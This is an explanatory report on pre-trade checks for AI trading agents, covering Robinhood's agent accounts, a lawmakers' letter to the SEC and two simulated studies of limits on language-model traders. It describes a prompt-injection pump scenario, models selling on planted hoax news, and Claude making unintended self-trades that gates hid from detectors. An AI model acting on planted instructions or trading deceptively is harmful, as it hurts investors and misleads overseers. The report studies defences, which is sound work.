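The SEC's rule does not cover futures, the contracts at the center of the 2010 flash crash. In 2015 the CFTC proposed detailed rules for futures, called Regulation AT. The proposal included limits on order size and on how many messages a firm could send, according to WatersTechnology's *CFTC Publishes New Wide-Ranging Automated Trading Rule For Futures*. It also set standards for developing, testing and monitoring trading algorithms. Trading firms and the brokers that clear their trades would have had to report to the exchanges on their controls and keep records for the exchanges to review.

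The CFTC called this a multilevel approach, and it was closer to the EU's rules than to the SEC's. The agency later dropped the proposal and in 2020 adopted broad principles, which require futures exchanges to have pre-trade controls against market disruption but largely let the exchanges choose those controls.

Detailed rules would have covered trading firms' own systems, where many accidents begin. Knight's disaster started with a faulty software installation, and an exchange cannot inspect every member's servers. A federal testing standard might have made such errors less likely. But detailed rules become outdated, and small trading firms would have had to pay for reports and records. Under broad principles, an exchange can adjust its controls without waiting for the CFTC, but it may hesitate to be strict with firms that pay it trading fees.

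Exchanges are also better placed to run checks on futures than on stocks, which trade on many venues. A futures contract usually trades on a single exchange, which can add up all of a firm's orders in it. But the exchange cannot see what the firm holds elsewhere, so its checks cannot replace the broker's credit limit.

The CFTC has since withdrawn another proposal, a set of rules on operational resilience, meaning how well firms cope with technical failures. Mondo Visione included the withdrawal in a list of CFTC actions published in November 2025, along with a new staff advisory on market volatility controls.

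The choice between placing the duty on the broker or on the exchange has a rough parallel for AI agents. If an agent makes all its purchases on one online marketplace, the marketplace could enforce a total limit for the owner, much as a futures exchange can for a single contract. It could no longer do so once the agent also bought from other shops.

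## Brokerage accounts traded by AI agents in 2026

On 27 May 2026 Robinhood, a US broker for individual investors, began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its stock-trading systems. It was an early case of AI agents sending orders through a firm that already had to run pre-trade checks. The checks applied without a new rule, but the market access rule covers orders and leaves open most questions about the agents that generate them.

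### How an agent places an order

Customers connect outside agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models use other companies' services. Robinhood runs a server that offers the agent tools, which are commands in a fixed format. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten tools in June. Eight look up information or simulate an order, one places a stock order and one cancels an order. At that stage agents could place only ordinary stock orders and could not sell short.

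A Robinhood customer's AI agent can trade only in a separate account that the customer opens and funds for it. But it can read the balances, positions and order history in all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. An agent that malfunctioned or fell under someone else's control could therefore expose information from accounts in which it cannot trade.

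On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced agents that run inside its own app. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that all of its roughly 29 million customers would get access that week. Customers choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and type instructions such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". Roberts added that eToro, Public and Coinbase let customers connect agents through MCP, but that no other broker offered agents for nontechnical customers on this scale.

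### How much money the agents control

Robinhood reported that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents by the end of September. On 27 October its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors that these accounts held more than $250 million, according to a Chinese translation of the call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That would be about $1,700 per account, or less if the number of accounts had grown since September. It was about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion that customers held on Robinhood's platform.

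Roberts also reported that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 times a day for each account, far too many to be mostly trades by people with $1,700 each. Most were probably requests for prices and balances, since eight of the ten tools in June only made such requests or simulated orders. The figure therefore measures activity on the connection rather than how often agents trade.

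### The limits that customers set

Robinhood leaves most decisions about an agent's limits to the customer. The table compares its controls for outside agents with those for agents in its app.

| Control | Outside agent connected through MCP | Agent in Robinhood's app |
|---|---|---|
| Money the agent can use | Whatever the customer moves into its account | The same |
| Size of each trade | No cap described in Robinhood's overview | Customer can set a limit |
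| Approval before a trade | Customer can require it, where available | On by default |
| Stopping the agent | Customer can disconnect it | The same |

The approval setting differs more than the table suggests. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* describes approvals as on by default, but the consumer guide Finder reported that Robinhood was still introducing them for accounts connected through MCP. A customer using an outside agent may therefore have to rely on the agent's instruction to ask first, and the agent could still place the trade if it ignored that instruction.

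Approvals also conflict with "Loops", a feature Robinhood advertised that lets an agent trade on a schedule or continuously, even while its owner sleeps. Anyone who wants trades overnight presumably has to turn approvals off. Robinhood also plans to open stock trading at weekends, which would add more hours when nobody is watching.

The simulation tool, which returns pre-trade warnings, is another weakness. It is separate from the tool that places orders, so an agent could presumably skip it. Even if the agent uses it, the warnings go to the program that wrote the order. Similarly, the Citigroup trader who made the mistake received the warnings about it and overrode them.

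According to Finder, the customer can pause or disconnect an agent with one tap and gets a notification after every trade. Robinhood (2026) called this approach "safety-always" in its launch announcement. Disconnecting the agent prevents new orders, but an order already waiting in the market can still trade unless someone cancels it. Under EU rules, a kill switch must also cancel open orders.

Notifications may also come too late. Robinhood warns that strategies run by AI can "move quickly, and be difficult to monitor or stop in real time". A customer who reads a notification after two minutes can disconnect the agent to prevent further trades, but not the trades it made during those two minutes.

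The May launch also included a virtual credit card for agents, Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*. It has two settings, a monthly limit and approval of each purchase. The market access rule does not apply to these purchases because they are not securities trades, so the only safeguards are the customer's settings and the card issuer's own controls.

### What the broker must check

When an agent asks Robinhood's server to buy $200 of a stock, the server passes the request to Robinhood's brokerage systems. These systems act as an agent gateway, because the agent has no connection of its own to an exchange and cannot send orders directly to one the way firms with naked access did.

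If Robinhood sends an order to a trading venue under one of its own identifiers, the market access rule applies in full, and Robinhood must run its credit, error and legal checks. The rule makes no exception for orders generated by a customer's software, and an AI agent counts as such software. The same checks would apply if an agent took control of the customer's web browser and clicked "buy", even if Robinhood did not know an agent was involved.

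The app uses two registered brokers. Robinhood Financial deals with customers, and Robinhood Securities clears the trades. The broker whose identifier is on the order must run the credit and error checks itself, and the agent's developer has no part in them.

The market access rule has a gap that matters for small investors. Brokers often send individual customers' stock orders to market makers that trade off-exchange. If a market maker fills the order itself, the order never reaches a trading venue, so the rule's wording does not cover it. Robinhood very likely runs the same checks on every order, because it would gain little from keeping two systems. But any obligation to check orders filled this way would have to come from other rules, such as a broker's general duty to supervise its business.

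### Why the customer's limits are a separate layer

The customer's own limits cannot replace the broker's checks. The market access rule requires the broker to have direct and exclusive control of its checks, and a limit that the customer can raise in an app does not meet that requirement. The rule also does not require brokers to offer customers such limits, so Robinhood could remove the cap on trade size without breaching the rule, provided its own checks remained.

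Both layers are useful because they catch different mistakes. For example, a customer might put $1,700 into the agent's account, set a limit of $200 per trade and ask for $200 of a stock that costs $5 a share. The table shows how each layer would probably respond to four errors, assuming the agent cannot borrow and approvals are off.

| Agent's error | Account balance | Customer's $200 limit | Broker's error filters |
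|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 200 shares, worth $1,000 | Allows it | Refuses it | Probably allow it |
| Repeats the $200 order every second | Refuses the ninth order | Allows each one | May refuse the repeats sooner |
| Buys $200 of the wrong company | Allows it | Allows it | Allow it |
| Buys and sells the same shares all day | Allows it | Allows each trade | Probably allow it |

The first error, like the Citigroup trader's, puts a number of units in place of an amount of money. The broker's filter would be unlikely to block an order for 200 shares at the market price, because many customers place such orders. Only the customer knows that $1,000 is too much, so only a limit based on the customer's wishes can catch the error.

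The broker's filter could handle the second error better than the customer's limit. Brokers can apply strict duplicate filters to individual investors, so they can refuse the third or fourth order with little risk of being wrong. If agents start to trade often and in small amounts, brokers may loosen these filters to avoid rejecting genuine orders, which would weaken protection for the customers who need it most.

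The last error shows a limit of the credit threshold, which measures exposure at one moment. An agent that buys, sells and buys again never holds more than $1,700 of stock. If each round trip costs 0.1% of the amount traded and the agent can reuse the proceeds at once, 200 round trips would cost about 18% of the account, or roughly $310. A daily limit on losses or on the number of trades would stop this, but the rule does not specifically require either.

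Still, the account balance is a good hard block. Agents' accounts start empty, as Tenev pointed out to investors, so a customer has to decide how much to put at risk. As long as an agent can only buy stocks with that money, the customer cannot lose more than the deposit. Short sales, borrowing and some options strategies can lose more than that, so letting agents use them would remove this limit. The lawmakers who wrote to the SEC in June saw signs that brokers would expand into options, futures and cryptocurrency, and Tenev said Robinhood was adding more kinds of assets.

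The credit threshold mainly protects the broker, which has almost nothing to lose if an agent wastes the money in a fully funded account. A broker with 150,000 small prepaid accounts therefore has little reason to tighten its checks beyond what regulators require.

### Crypto and other trades outside the rule

The market access rule covers securities that trade on an exchange or an alternative trading system. Bitcoin and similar coins are not securities under US law, so the rule does not apply when an agent trades them. Robinhood offers these trades through a separate company, Robinhood Crypto, which operates under state licenses, including one from New York's financial regulator. Coinbase, best known as a crypto exchange, also accepts customers' agents.

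Rule 15c3-5 does not require a crypto firm to set credit thresholds or have its chief executive certify its risk checks, so SEC examiners cannot cite the firm under that rule for lacking them. The firm may still run the same checks as a broker, and it has commercial reasons to refuse absurd orders. Crypto also trades around the clock, so an unattended agent has more time to go wrong.

Futures also fall outside the SEC's rule and come under the CFTC's broad principles. A customer could therefore give one agent the same instruction for a stock, a coin and a futures contract and get three different levels of mandatory protection. The customer probably wouldn't notice, since the orders start in the same conversation.

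### "Does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit"

Robinhood tells customers that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents". It also disclaims responsibility for losses from agents' decisions and says customers assume all the risk of their agents' orders.

Robinhood's statement about supervision may be true of the agent, but it does not affect the checks. The market access rule requires a broker to test orders before they go out. It does not require the broker to know how an agent chose them, just as it did not require brokers in 2011 to understand their customers' algorithms. A disclaimer also cannot release the broker from the rule, because the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 voids any agreement to waive compliance with its rules. Robinhood does not claim that its disclaimer does this. The disclaimer deals with who bears the loss.

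The two come close in places. The rule requires surveillance staff to receive immediate reports of trades, so Robinhood has to watch what agents' accounts do even if it does not watch the agents. According to Finder, its support staff can also help settle disputes by comparing what a customer asked for with what the agent did. This is a form of auditing, although it happens after a complaint. It would be a valuable record if Robinhood reviewed a sample of cases without complaints.

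The "does not control" disclaimer fits outside agents better than the newer ones in the app. With an outside agent, the customer picks the software and Robinhood only accepts its orders. In the app, Robinhood decides which models to offer, connects them to data and builds the screen where customers give instructions. Robinhood still does not make the models, but the disclaimer has become harder to accept without qualification.

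Robinhood told Fortune that offering agents is not financial advice, and that following an agent's suggestion is like asking the internet or a friend. The distinction matters because a US broker that recommends a trade to an individual must act in that customer's best interest under a rule called Regulation Best Interest. But an agent, unlike a friend, appears inside the broker's app with permission to place the order. Roberts described legal liability as unsettled.

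### The letter from House Democrats

On 23 June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, and five colleagues wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins, asking for written answers to 13 questions by 31 July. The law firm Orrick counted eight lawmakers in its summary, *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026), but the letter has seven signatures.

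| No. | What the lawmakers asked the SEC |
|---|---|
| 1 | Has it consulted the brokers and AI firms involved? |
| 2 | Did it give any of them formal approval, relief or guidance? |
| 3 | What guardrails does it require or recommend? |
| 4 | What duties and liability do AI developers have? |
| 5 | Has it required or recommended specific controls, such as limits on funding, positions and order size, approvals and logs? |
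| 6 | Does a customer's use of an outside agent reduce the broker's duties? |
| 7 | When must an agent or its developer register as a broker or adviser? |
| 8 | Must agents, or the firms behind them, act in the user's best interest, disclose conflicts and keep records? |
| 9 | Has it analyzed whether AI models can comply with securities law? |
| 10 | Which rules govern AI developers' use of customers' data? |
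| 11 | Could agents with similar training herd together or manipulate markets? |
| 12 | Has it assessed the risk that agents act on false, outdated or planted information? |
| 13 | Are its powers sufficient, or does Congress need to act? |

The market access rule already answers part of questions 3, 5 and 6, since a customer's choice of an AI agent does not reduce the broker's duty to run its checks. The rule does not help with questions 4, 7 and 8, because it places no duties on AI developers. *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), from Rep. Bill Foster's office, also described the letter as asking about the responsibilities of "AI agents themselves". A program cannot pay a fine, so in practice any duty would have to fall on a person or company.

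Question 12 includes prompt injection, in which someone plants text on a web page or in a message so that an agent reads it as an instruction. Suppose a fraudster who owns shares in a tiny company gets 10,000 agents to buy $1,000 of them each. Every order is small, affordable and near the current price, so the filters would let it through. Together the orders would total $10 million and push up the price, and the fraudster could then sell. A check on one customer's orders would miss this, so the broker would have to compare customers to notice that thousands of agents' accounts were suddenly buying the same obscure stock.

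The SEC had not publicly answered by 13 August, two weeks after the deadline, according to *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026). Atkins's page of public statements also listed nothing on the subject since the deadline. The blog is a modest source, and the SEC may have replied privately. The lawmakers were in the House minority and could not force an answer by themselves. Robinhood offered agents to all its customers about two months after the deadline.

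### The brokers' case and the critics' case

Tenev presents the agents as a way to give ordinary people "tools once reserved for hedge funds, big banks, and quant firms". On safety, Robinhood argues that customers decide how much money to risk, can require approval and can stop the agent at any time. Robinhood does not promise that the agent will be right. In this view, an agent is one more way for customers to make their own decisions, and brokers have long accepted orders from customers who got the idea elsewhere.

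This argument is convincing about the size of losses. A customer who moves $500 into an account that can only buy stocks can lose at most $500, however badly the agent behaves. That is a tighter limit than Knight had on 1 August 2012 or Citigroup's London broker had on 2 May 2022. The argument is less convincing about control, because many customers will probably keep the default settings, approve trades out of habit or turn approvals off so that the agent can work overnight.

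Foster and Sherman accept that agents may help investors make faster and better-informed decisions. But they say that customers expect certain protections from a registered broker, and that the disclaimers make it unclear who is responsible when an agent fails. They argue that a model may favor certain companies or products because of its training data, and may not know the customer's finances or when the customer will need the money. Its output is also hard to reproduce, which would make disputes difficult to settle. They urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal, which it never adopted, on conflicts of interest when brokers use predictive software.

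Pre-trade checks do not address most of this. A filter cannot detect that a retired teacher should not put her savings into one small company, and the market access rule does not require it to. Regulators who want agents to give suitable advice will have to use the rules on advice. The critics' case would be stronger with evidence of actual harm, but the letter, which came less than a month after Robinhood's launch, describes only risks.

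Their worry about herding concerns the whole market. If many agents run on the same few models and read the same news, they may buy or sell the same stocks together. Roberts raised a similar possibility, that agents might confer and move into or out of an asset together.

Robinhood's agentic accounts hold $250 million in total, so even if they all sold at once, the sale would be less than a fifth of the $1.4 billion that Citigroup's London broker sold by mistake in 14 minutes. It could still move the share price of a small company. The total could also grow quickly if even a modest share of Robinhood's 29 million customers used the agents.

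The market access rule limits each customer's exposure and the broker's own, but it has no threshold for many agents making the same trade. 150,000 agents could each stay within their limits while placing the same order. A broker could add a limit on its agents' combined orders in one stock, but it would then have to decide whose orders to refuse, and it would not see orders from agents at other brokers.

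## Two simulated tests of limits on language-model traders

A broker can check every order and still miss many agents selling the same stock. Two preprints from the autumn of 2026 used simulated markets to test limits on language-model traders. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) put hundreds of agents into one market and tried several ways of stopping them from crashing it. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave one agent at a time an ordinary trading job and measured how much a set of order checks hindered it.

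### How three models reacted to bad news

Wang and Saxena first measured what three language models would do with a holding of 300 shares. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received each of 108 market descriptions three times and had to answer buy, sell or hold, with a number of shares.

The descriptions gave recent prices and the position's profit or loss. They covered three large companies and nine price changes over the previous five minutes, from a 6% fall to a 6% rise. The position was new in half of the descriptions and had already lost 3% in the other half. Half also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

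DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold in 77% of cases. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares. Without the report, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek sold after large falls if its position was already losing money, doing so in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6%. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

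When many agents trade in the same market, those that sell because the price is falling can deepen a crash that somebody else started. Agents that ignore prices cannot do that, but they can still start a crash if they all react to the same news.

Luna and DeepSeek also sold in most cases when the news was that the company had cut its forecast or that its chief executive had resigned. A longer prompt, in which analysts summarized the market and a risk manager urged caution, made little difference.

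The researchers then replayed four real hoaxes. In 2000 a fake press release cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes, and all three models sold everything each time they read a version of it. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 cases when it read a false tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013 or a fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023, usually answering that the news needed confirmation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of cases.

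Gemini's answers to the tweet also show a problem with testing models on famous events. The original tweet named Barack Obama, and Gemini sold in only 28% of cases. Most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. When "the President" replaced his name, Gemini sold in 96% of cases. It had apparently memorized the hoax, which would not help it with a new one.

### A market with one stock

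The simulated market trades a single stock for an hour. The stock is always worth $100, so any lower price is a mistake. The price changes every second according to this formula:

price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

The factor λ is the effect of one share on the price. It starts at $0.0004 and can rise to five times that after a minute of volatile prices, because real markets also absorb fewer orders at such times. Simulated value traders pull the price back toward $100, buying 80 shares a second for every dollar it is below that level.

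If somebody sells at a steady rate, the price falls until the value traders buy as fast as the seller sells:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

For example, a program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, so the price should fall by about $2.50. In the simulation it fell by 2.6%. A program that sells 220,000 shares over five minutes should lower the price by about $9.17, and in the simulation it fell by 9.2%. Wang and Saxena chose that size to resemble the crash of 6 May 2010.

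Each agent starts with 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, which is how long TradingAgents, a popular free program in which several language models discuss a trade, took when the researchers timed it. The agents act at different times. They buy or sell with the probabilities that the researchers had measured for one of the three models, without calling a language model for each decision.

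The researchers ran each setting 50 times with different random noise and between 0 and 800 agents. They counted any fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

### Crashes that the agents started or deepened

The false report about an SEC investigation lowered the price by only 0.1% with no agents in the market. With DeepSeek agents, it caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, the market crashed in every run for each of the three models.

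With 400 agents the price fell by an average of about 9.6%, and in a typical run it recovered within minutes. Because their agents had sold far below $100, the owners ended up on average 5.2% worse off than if they had held their shares. Someone who had bet on a lower price before publishing the report would have profited without hacking any of the agents.

The steady-selling formula explains only part of this fall. If 14 in 15 of the 400 agents see the report, as the researchers assumed, and those agents all sell within four minutes, they sell about 467 shares a second, which should lower the price by about $5.80. The rest probably comes from the rising λ and from orders that happen to arrive together, since one agent's sale moves the price by 12 cents in a calm market and up to 60 cents in a volatile one. When Wang and Saxena kept λ constant, 200 agents no longer caused any crashes, but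 400 still caused one every time.

The agents could also turn an ordinary sell-off into a crash without any false news. The smaller selling program lowered the price by 2.6% on its own and by 6.7% with 400 DeepSeek agents in the market. The larger program lowered it by 9.2% on its own and by 17.3% with the DeepSeek agents. With Gemini agents, the larger program lowered the price by only 10.8%, because some of them bought. Luna agents did not affect the size of the fall.

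The fund company's program fell into a similar loop in 2010, though it reacted to trading volume and DeepSeek's agents reacted to price. The loop got worse when the agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, and the fall reached 35.9%.

### Limits outside the model

The checks that the market access rule requires would probably have passed these orders. Each agent sent one order to sell 300 shares that its owner already held, at the market price. The sale did not add to the owner's exposure, so a credit threshold would not have applied, and the price and size would not have triggered an error filter. Wang and Saxena therefore tested other kinds of limits.

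| Limit | What triggers it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Within a minute, the price falls by more than three times its typical one-minute movement in a calm market | Blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes |
| Hard limits | The agent already holds 300 shares, or has lost more than 3% of a full position ($900) | Blocks further buying, or stops the agent from trading |
| Second source | No other source confirms a headline | Keeps the agent from acting on the headline |
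| Exchange pause | The price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band 5% above or below its five-minute average | Halts all trading for five minutes |

The freeze and the hard limits run in ordinary code and use market data or the broker's prices. The model cannot change them, whatever it has read. The table shows the average deepest fall, in percent, with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Limits in place | False report | Small sell-off | 2010-sized crash |
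|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents without limits | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Hard limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Second source | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Freeze, hard limits and second source | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Exchange pause alone | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |

The freeze worked best on its own because a few sales are enough to set it off. By a rough calculation from the simulation's settings, it triggers when the price falls about 16 cents, and a single agent's sale lowers the price by 12 cents. Each agent's gateway would need only the public share price, so brokers would not have to add up one another's orders.

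Hard limits worked almost as well against falling prices, but the market still crashed in 6% of runs after the false report. In those runs the agents sold at once, before any of them had lost money, so the loss limit took effect too late.

A loss limit must also halt the agent's trading rather than sell its shares. Wang and Saxena gave the agents stop-loss orders, which many investors use to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level. With the orders set at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales pushed the price down to other agents' limits, and their sales pushed it down further. The freeze did not prevent this in the 2010-sized crash, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it.

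Requiring a second source had no effect on agents that sold because of prices. When the check failed for a random half of the 400 agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs. The four real hoaxes came from a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press release service, so a check that only looked at the name of the source would probably have accepted all four.

### Why the exchange pause did not start

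The pause represents Limit Up-Limit Down, which US exchanges use to stop sudden price moves in individual stocks. The pause did not start in any of the 300 runs in which 200 or 400 agents reacted to the false report.

The reason is that the agents sold over four minutes, so the average that sets the band fell along with the price. If the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, the average over the last five minutes is $96.80. The lower edge of the band is then about $91.96, so the price has dropped 8% without reaching it.

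The pause did start in the 2010-sized crash, about twice per run, and reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%. That still left the price well below its level without agents. Wang and Saxena modeled only the main features of the real mechanism, so these figures apply to their simplified version.

Unlike the freeze, the exchange pause stops everyone, so exchanges cannot trigger it every time a stock falls by 16 cents. An agent's gateway can react much sooner because it stops only the agent, and most owners would lose little by waiting ten minutes.

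The freeze also stopped agents needlessly when there was no shock, an average of 0.6 times an hour for the 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times for the Gemini agents. Gemini's figure was higher because its agents moved the price more with their own purchases. Raising the trigger from three times the typical movement to five reduced the averages to 0.2 and 1.5 stops an hour, respectively. With the looser trigger and the hard limits together, the price still fell at most 1.5 percentage points further than without agents.

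A freeze might also trap owners in a stock whose true value has fallen. To test this, the researchers lowered the stock's true value by 8%. Agents without limits sold so much that the price fell at least 9.6% below the new value, and their owners did worse than if they had kept the stock. With the freeze and the hard limits, the price settled close to the new value. But this result depends on the value traders, who always know what the stock is worth.

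### What happened when the settings changed

Wang and Saxena repeated the experiment with 15 different settings. The table shows how often the false report caused a crash in some of these settings. The agents used DeepSeek's measured decisions except where noted.

| Setting | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Main settings | 93% | 100% |
| Twice as many value traders | 0% | 100% |
| Half the agents see the report | 0% | 100% |
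| A mixture of the three models | 92% | 100% |
| Five different investor personalities | 4% | 100% |
| Agents decide every 1 to 10 minutes, each at its own pace | 0% | 13% |

The last row matters most because real agents do not share a clock. When the simulated agents' sales were spread over a longer time, the value traders could absorb them. But with 600 agents, the market still crashed in 97% of runs. In all 15 settings, the freeze and hard limits together kept the price within 1.1 percentage points of its level without agents.

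Robinhood's approvals would probably spread sales out in a similar way, because some owners would answer in seconds and others hours later. Some would also refuse to sell, unless they had read and believed the same false report.

The researchers also checked whether using recorded probabilities had distorted the result. In 15 runs, Luna itself made every agent's decision in the ten minutes after the report, using prices that its own agents had moved. The market crashed in 14 of them, the same number as with recorded probabilities.

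### How much money a crash would take

The 400 agents together hold $12 million of one stock. In this market, selling that amount over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, which Wang and Saxena compare to a thinly traded stock. They found that it takes proportionally more agents to crash a deeper market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. They note that 1,500 is only about 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood reported in September 2026.

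The comparison makes a crash look easier than it would be, because each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the stock. At the average Robinhood balance of about $1,700, it would take about 7,000 accounts to hold $12 million of the stock, and about 26,000 to hold the $45 million in the deeper market. Those 26,000 are about 18% of the accounts, and they would all have to put their entire balance in one stock and act on the same false report. This is very unlikely for a large company but more plausible for a small one that becomes popular with agents.

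The market model is also artificial. Its value traders never run out of money or lose their nerve, which makes crashes milder and shorter than real ones could be. It also has no people who might panic or recognize the hoax, and their absence could make crashes either milder or more severe. So the exact number of agents matters much less than the general finding that the agents sold everything in a few minutes and that a simple rule outside the language model stopped them.

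Outside finance, a false report could similarly make many agents act together. If a website wrongly reported that a glove factory had closed, thousands of dental practices' agents might order extra gloves the same morning, each order below its practice's $300 limit. A gateway could delay glove orders when the price jumps. But a shop may sell out without changing its price, so the gateway would not always have a public signal like a share price.

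### Published trading agents without limits of their own

Wang and Saxena also examined 15 designs for trading agents from academic papers. Seven had publicly released code, and none of the seven programs enforced a stop-loss, a position limit or a loss limit outside the language model. In TradingAgents, which has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the model fills in a stop-loss figure, but no other part of the program acts on it. QuantAgent's code does not contain the risk-control agent that its paper describes.

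The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 three separate times on each program to find and label the relevant code. The model had already seen their ratings of the papers, which may have influenced it. A separate text search, like all three runs, found no commands for sending orders in any of the programs.

These programs have less need of position limits because they are research prototypes that produce recommendations or test strategies on old prices, and do not place orders. The danger begins when someone connects one to a brokerage account, because the broker's checks are then the only hard limits.

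*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 systems whose trading decisions had been tested in a simulated or real market. Only 47 of the evaluations explicitly accounted for trading costs, and the same number described how orders would execute.

### The gates in TradeGauntlet

Nandi and colleagues studied the orders of one agent at a time in a simulated limit order book, the list of buy and sell orders waiting at a venue. They distinguished a gate, which can reject an order before it reaches the market, from a detector, which examines orders afterwards and raises an alert. The market access rule covers both stages.

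The researchers compared two gates. Both use the market's depth, which is roughly the quantity that other traders offer at the best price.

| Gate | Orders it rejects |
|---|---|
| Per-order gate | Any order larger than twice the depth |
| | Any order that would put the agent's waiting orders at a third price on the same side |
| | Any order that would trade with one of the agent's own |
| Aggregate gate | All of the above |
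| | Any order that would take the agent's waiting orders on one side above twice the depth in total |

If the depth is 10 lots (a lot is a standard quantity of shares), the per-order gate rejects a single order for 60 lots but accepts six orders for 10 lots each at the same price. The aggregate gate accepts the first two of those six orders and rejects the third. The dental practice's $300 limit on each order had the same weakness as the per-order gate.

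Both gates can also temporarily block new orders if the agent has recently cancelled more than 90% of its orders, provided there were at least 20. Even without a gate, the simulation limited the agent's total position.

### What the gates did to Claude's trading

Two Anthropic models traded in 1,680 sessions of 12 minutes each, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its own orders and trades, and the reason for any rejected order, then chose its next orders.

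One task was to buy 40 lots cheaply. The other was to act as a market maker, which offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices. In half the sessions, the prompt also contained a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

Neither model triggered an alert while buying. As a market maker, each sometimes traded with its own earlier order. Regulators object to such self-trades because they make a stock look busier than it is, and a trader may make them deliberately to mislead others. Nothing in the results suggests that Claude did so deliberately. The table shows Sonnet's results as a market maker, with the lots that Sonnet both bought and sold in the last column.

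| Prompt | Gate | Sessions with a self-trade | Lots bought and sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Task only | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| With reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| With reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |

Haiku traded with itself in only 3 of 240 sessions without a gate. Both gates reduced its self-trades to zero.

Across both prompts, the aggregate gate reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by about 15%. Of the 89 orders it rejected, 9 broke the cap on the total, 16 would have traded with Sonnet's own orders, and 63 were at a third price. An operator who wanted to reduce this loss should therefore reconsider the rule about prices before the cap. Operators could see this easily if the gateway recorded the reason for each rejection.

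The drop also seems to depend on the prompt. Sonnet's average fell by 21% when it had only the task and by 8% with the reminder, though each figure comes from about 30 sessions. The reminder reduced Sonnet's self-trades without a clear effect on its trading. Haiku, which rarely traded with itself, lost 2.8 lots and did not measurably benefit from the reminder. A reminder is easier to add than a gate, but Sonnet still traded with itself twice after reading it.

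### How a gate can guarantee zero alerts

The gates rejected any order that would trade with one of the agent's own orders, so a detector for self-trades could not raise an alert. The absence of alerts shows that the gates worked but not whether Sonnet had stopped trying to trade with itself, and the 16 rejected orders show that it had not.

Nandi and colleagues proved a similar result for the cap on the total. One of their detectors adds up an agent's waiting orders near the best price, and it raises an alert only if they come to at least three times the market's depth. The aggregate gate keeps the total to twice the depth. Orders can only shrink while they wait, as other traders fill parts of them or the agent cancels them. If the gate allows *m* times the depth and the detector needs *k* times, then:

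waiting orders ≤ *m* × depth at the last accepted order ≤ *m* × largest depth

Whenever *m* is smaller than *k*, the total cannot reach *k* times the largest depth, and the detector stays silent whatever the agent does.

A detector can also raise no alerts because it measures the wrong thing. The researchers wrote a script that showed the market a large total quantity, split into six ordinary orders, and then cancelled most of it. Without a gate, the detectors that measured the size of each order and the number of prices raised no alerts in 40 runs, while a detector that added the orders together raised an alert in every run. With the aggregate gate in place, that detector raised none. A supervisor who saw only the two results with no alerts could not tell that the first was due to weak detectors and the second to a strong gate.

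An ordinary spending gateway can hide the same information. If the dental practice's gateway refuses any order over $300 and its monitor raises an alert for orders over $500, the monitor will never raise an alert. The practice should look at the refusals instead, because forty in a week would be a sign that something is wrong with the agent, even though no bad order went through.

A trained detector in TradeGauntlet caught more suspicious strategies than the fixed rules did, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by an honest market maker that often replaced its orders. Even with the caps in place, a program that searched for misleading strategies got part of the benefit of moving prices in several of the simulated markets, although the strategies lost money overall. When asked to look for such strategies, Sonnet refused in all 240 rounds, though the researchers tried only one prompt.

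### Stricter gates and longer sessions

The researchers also ran simple scripts that traded honestly, to see which ones the gates would harm. When the total was capped at twice the depth, two scripts that bought gradually and a small market maker were almost unaffected. When the cap equaled the depth, one of the buying scripts completed 20 percentage points less of its order, and two larger market makers could hardly trade.

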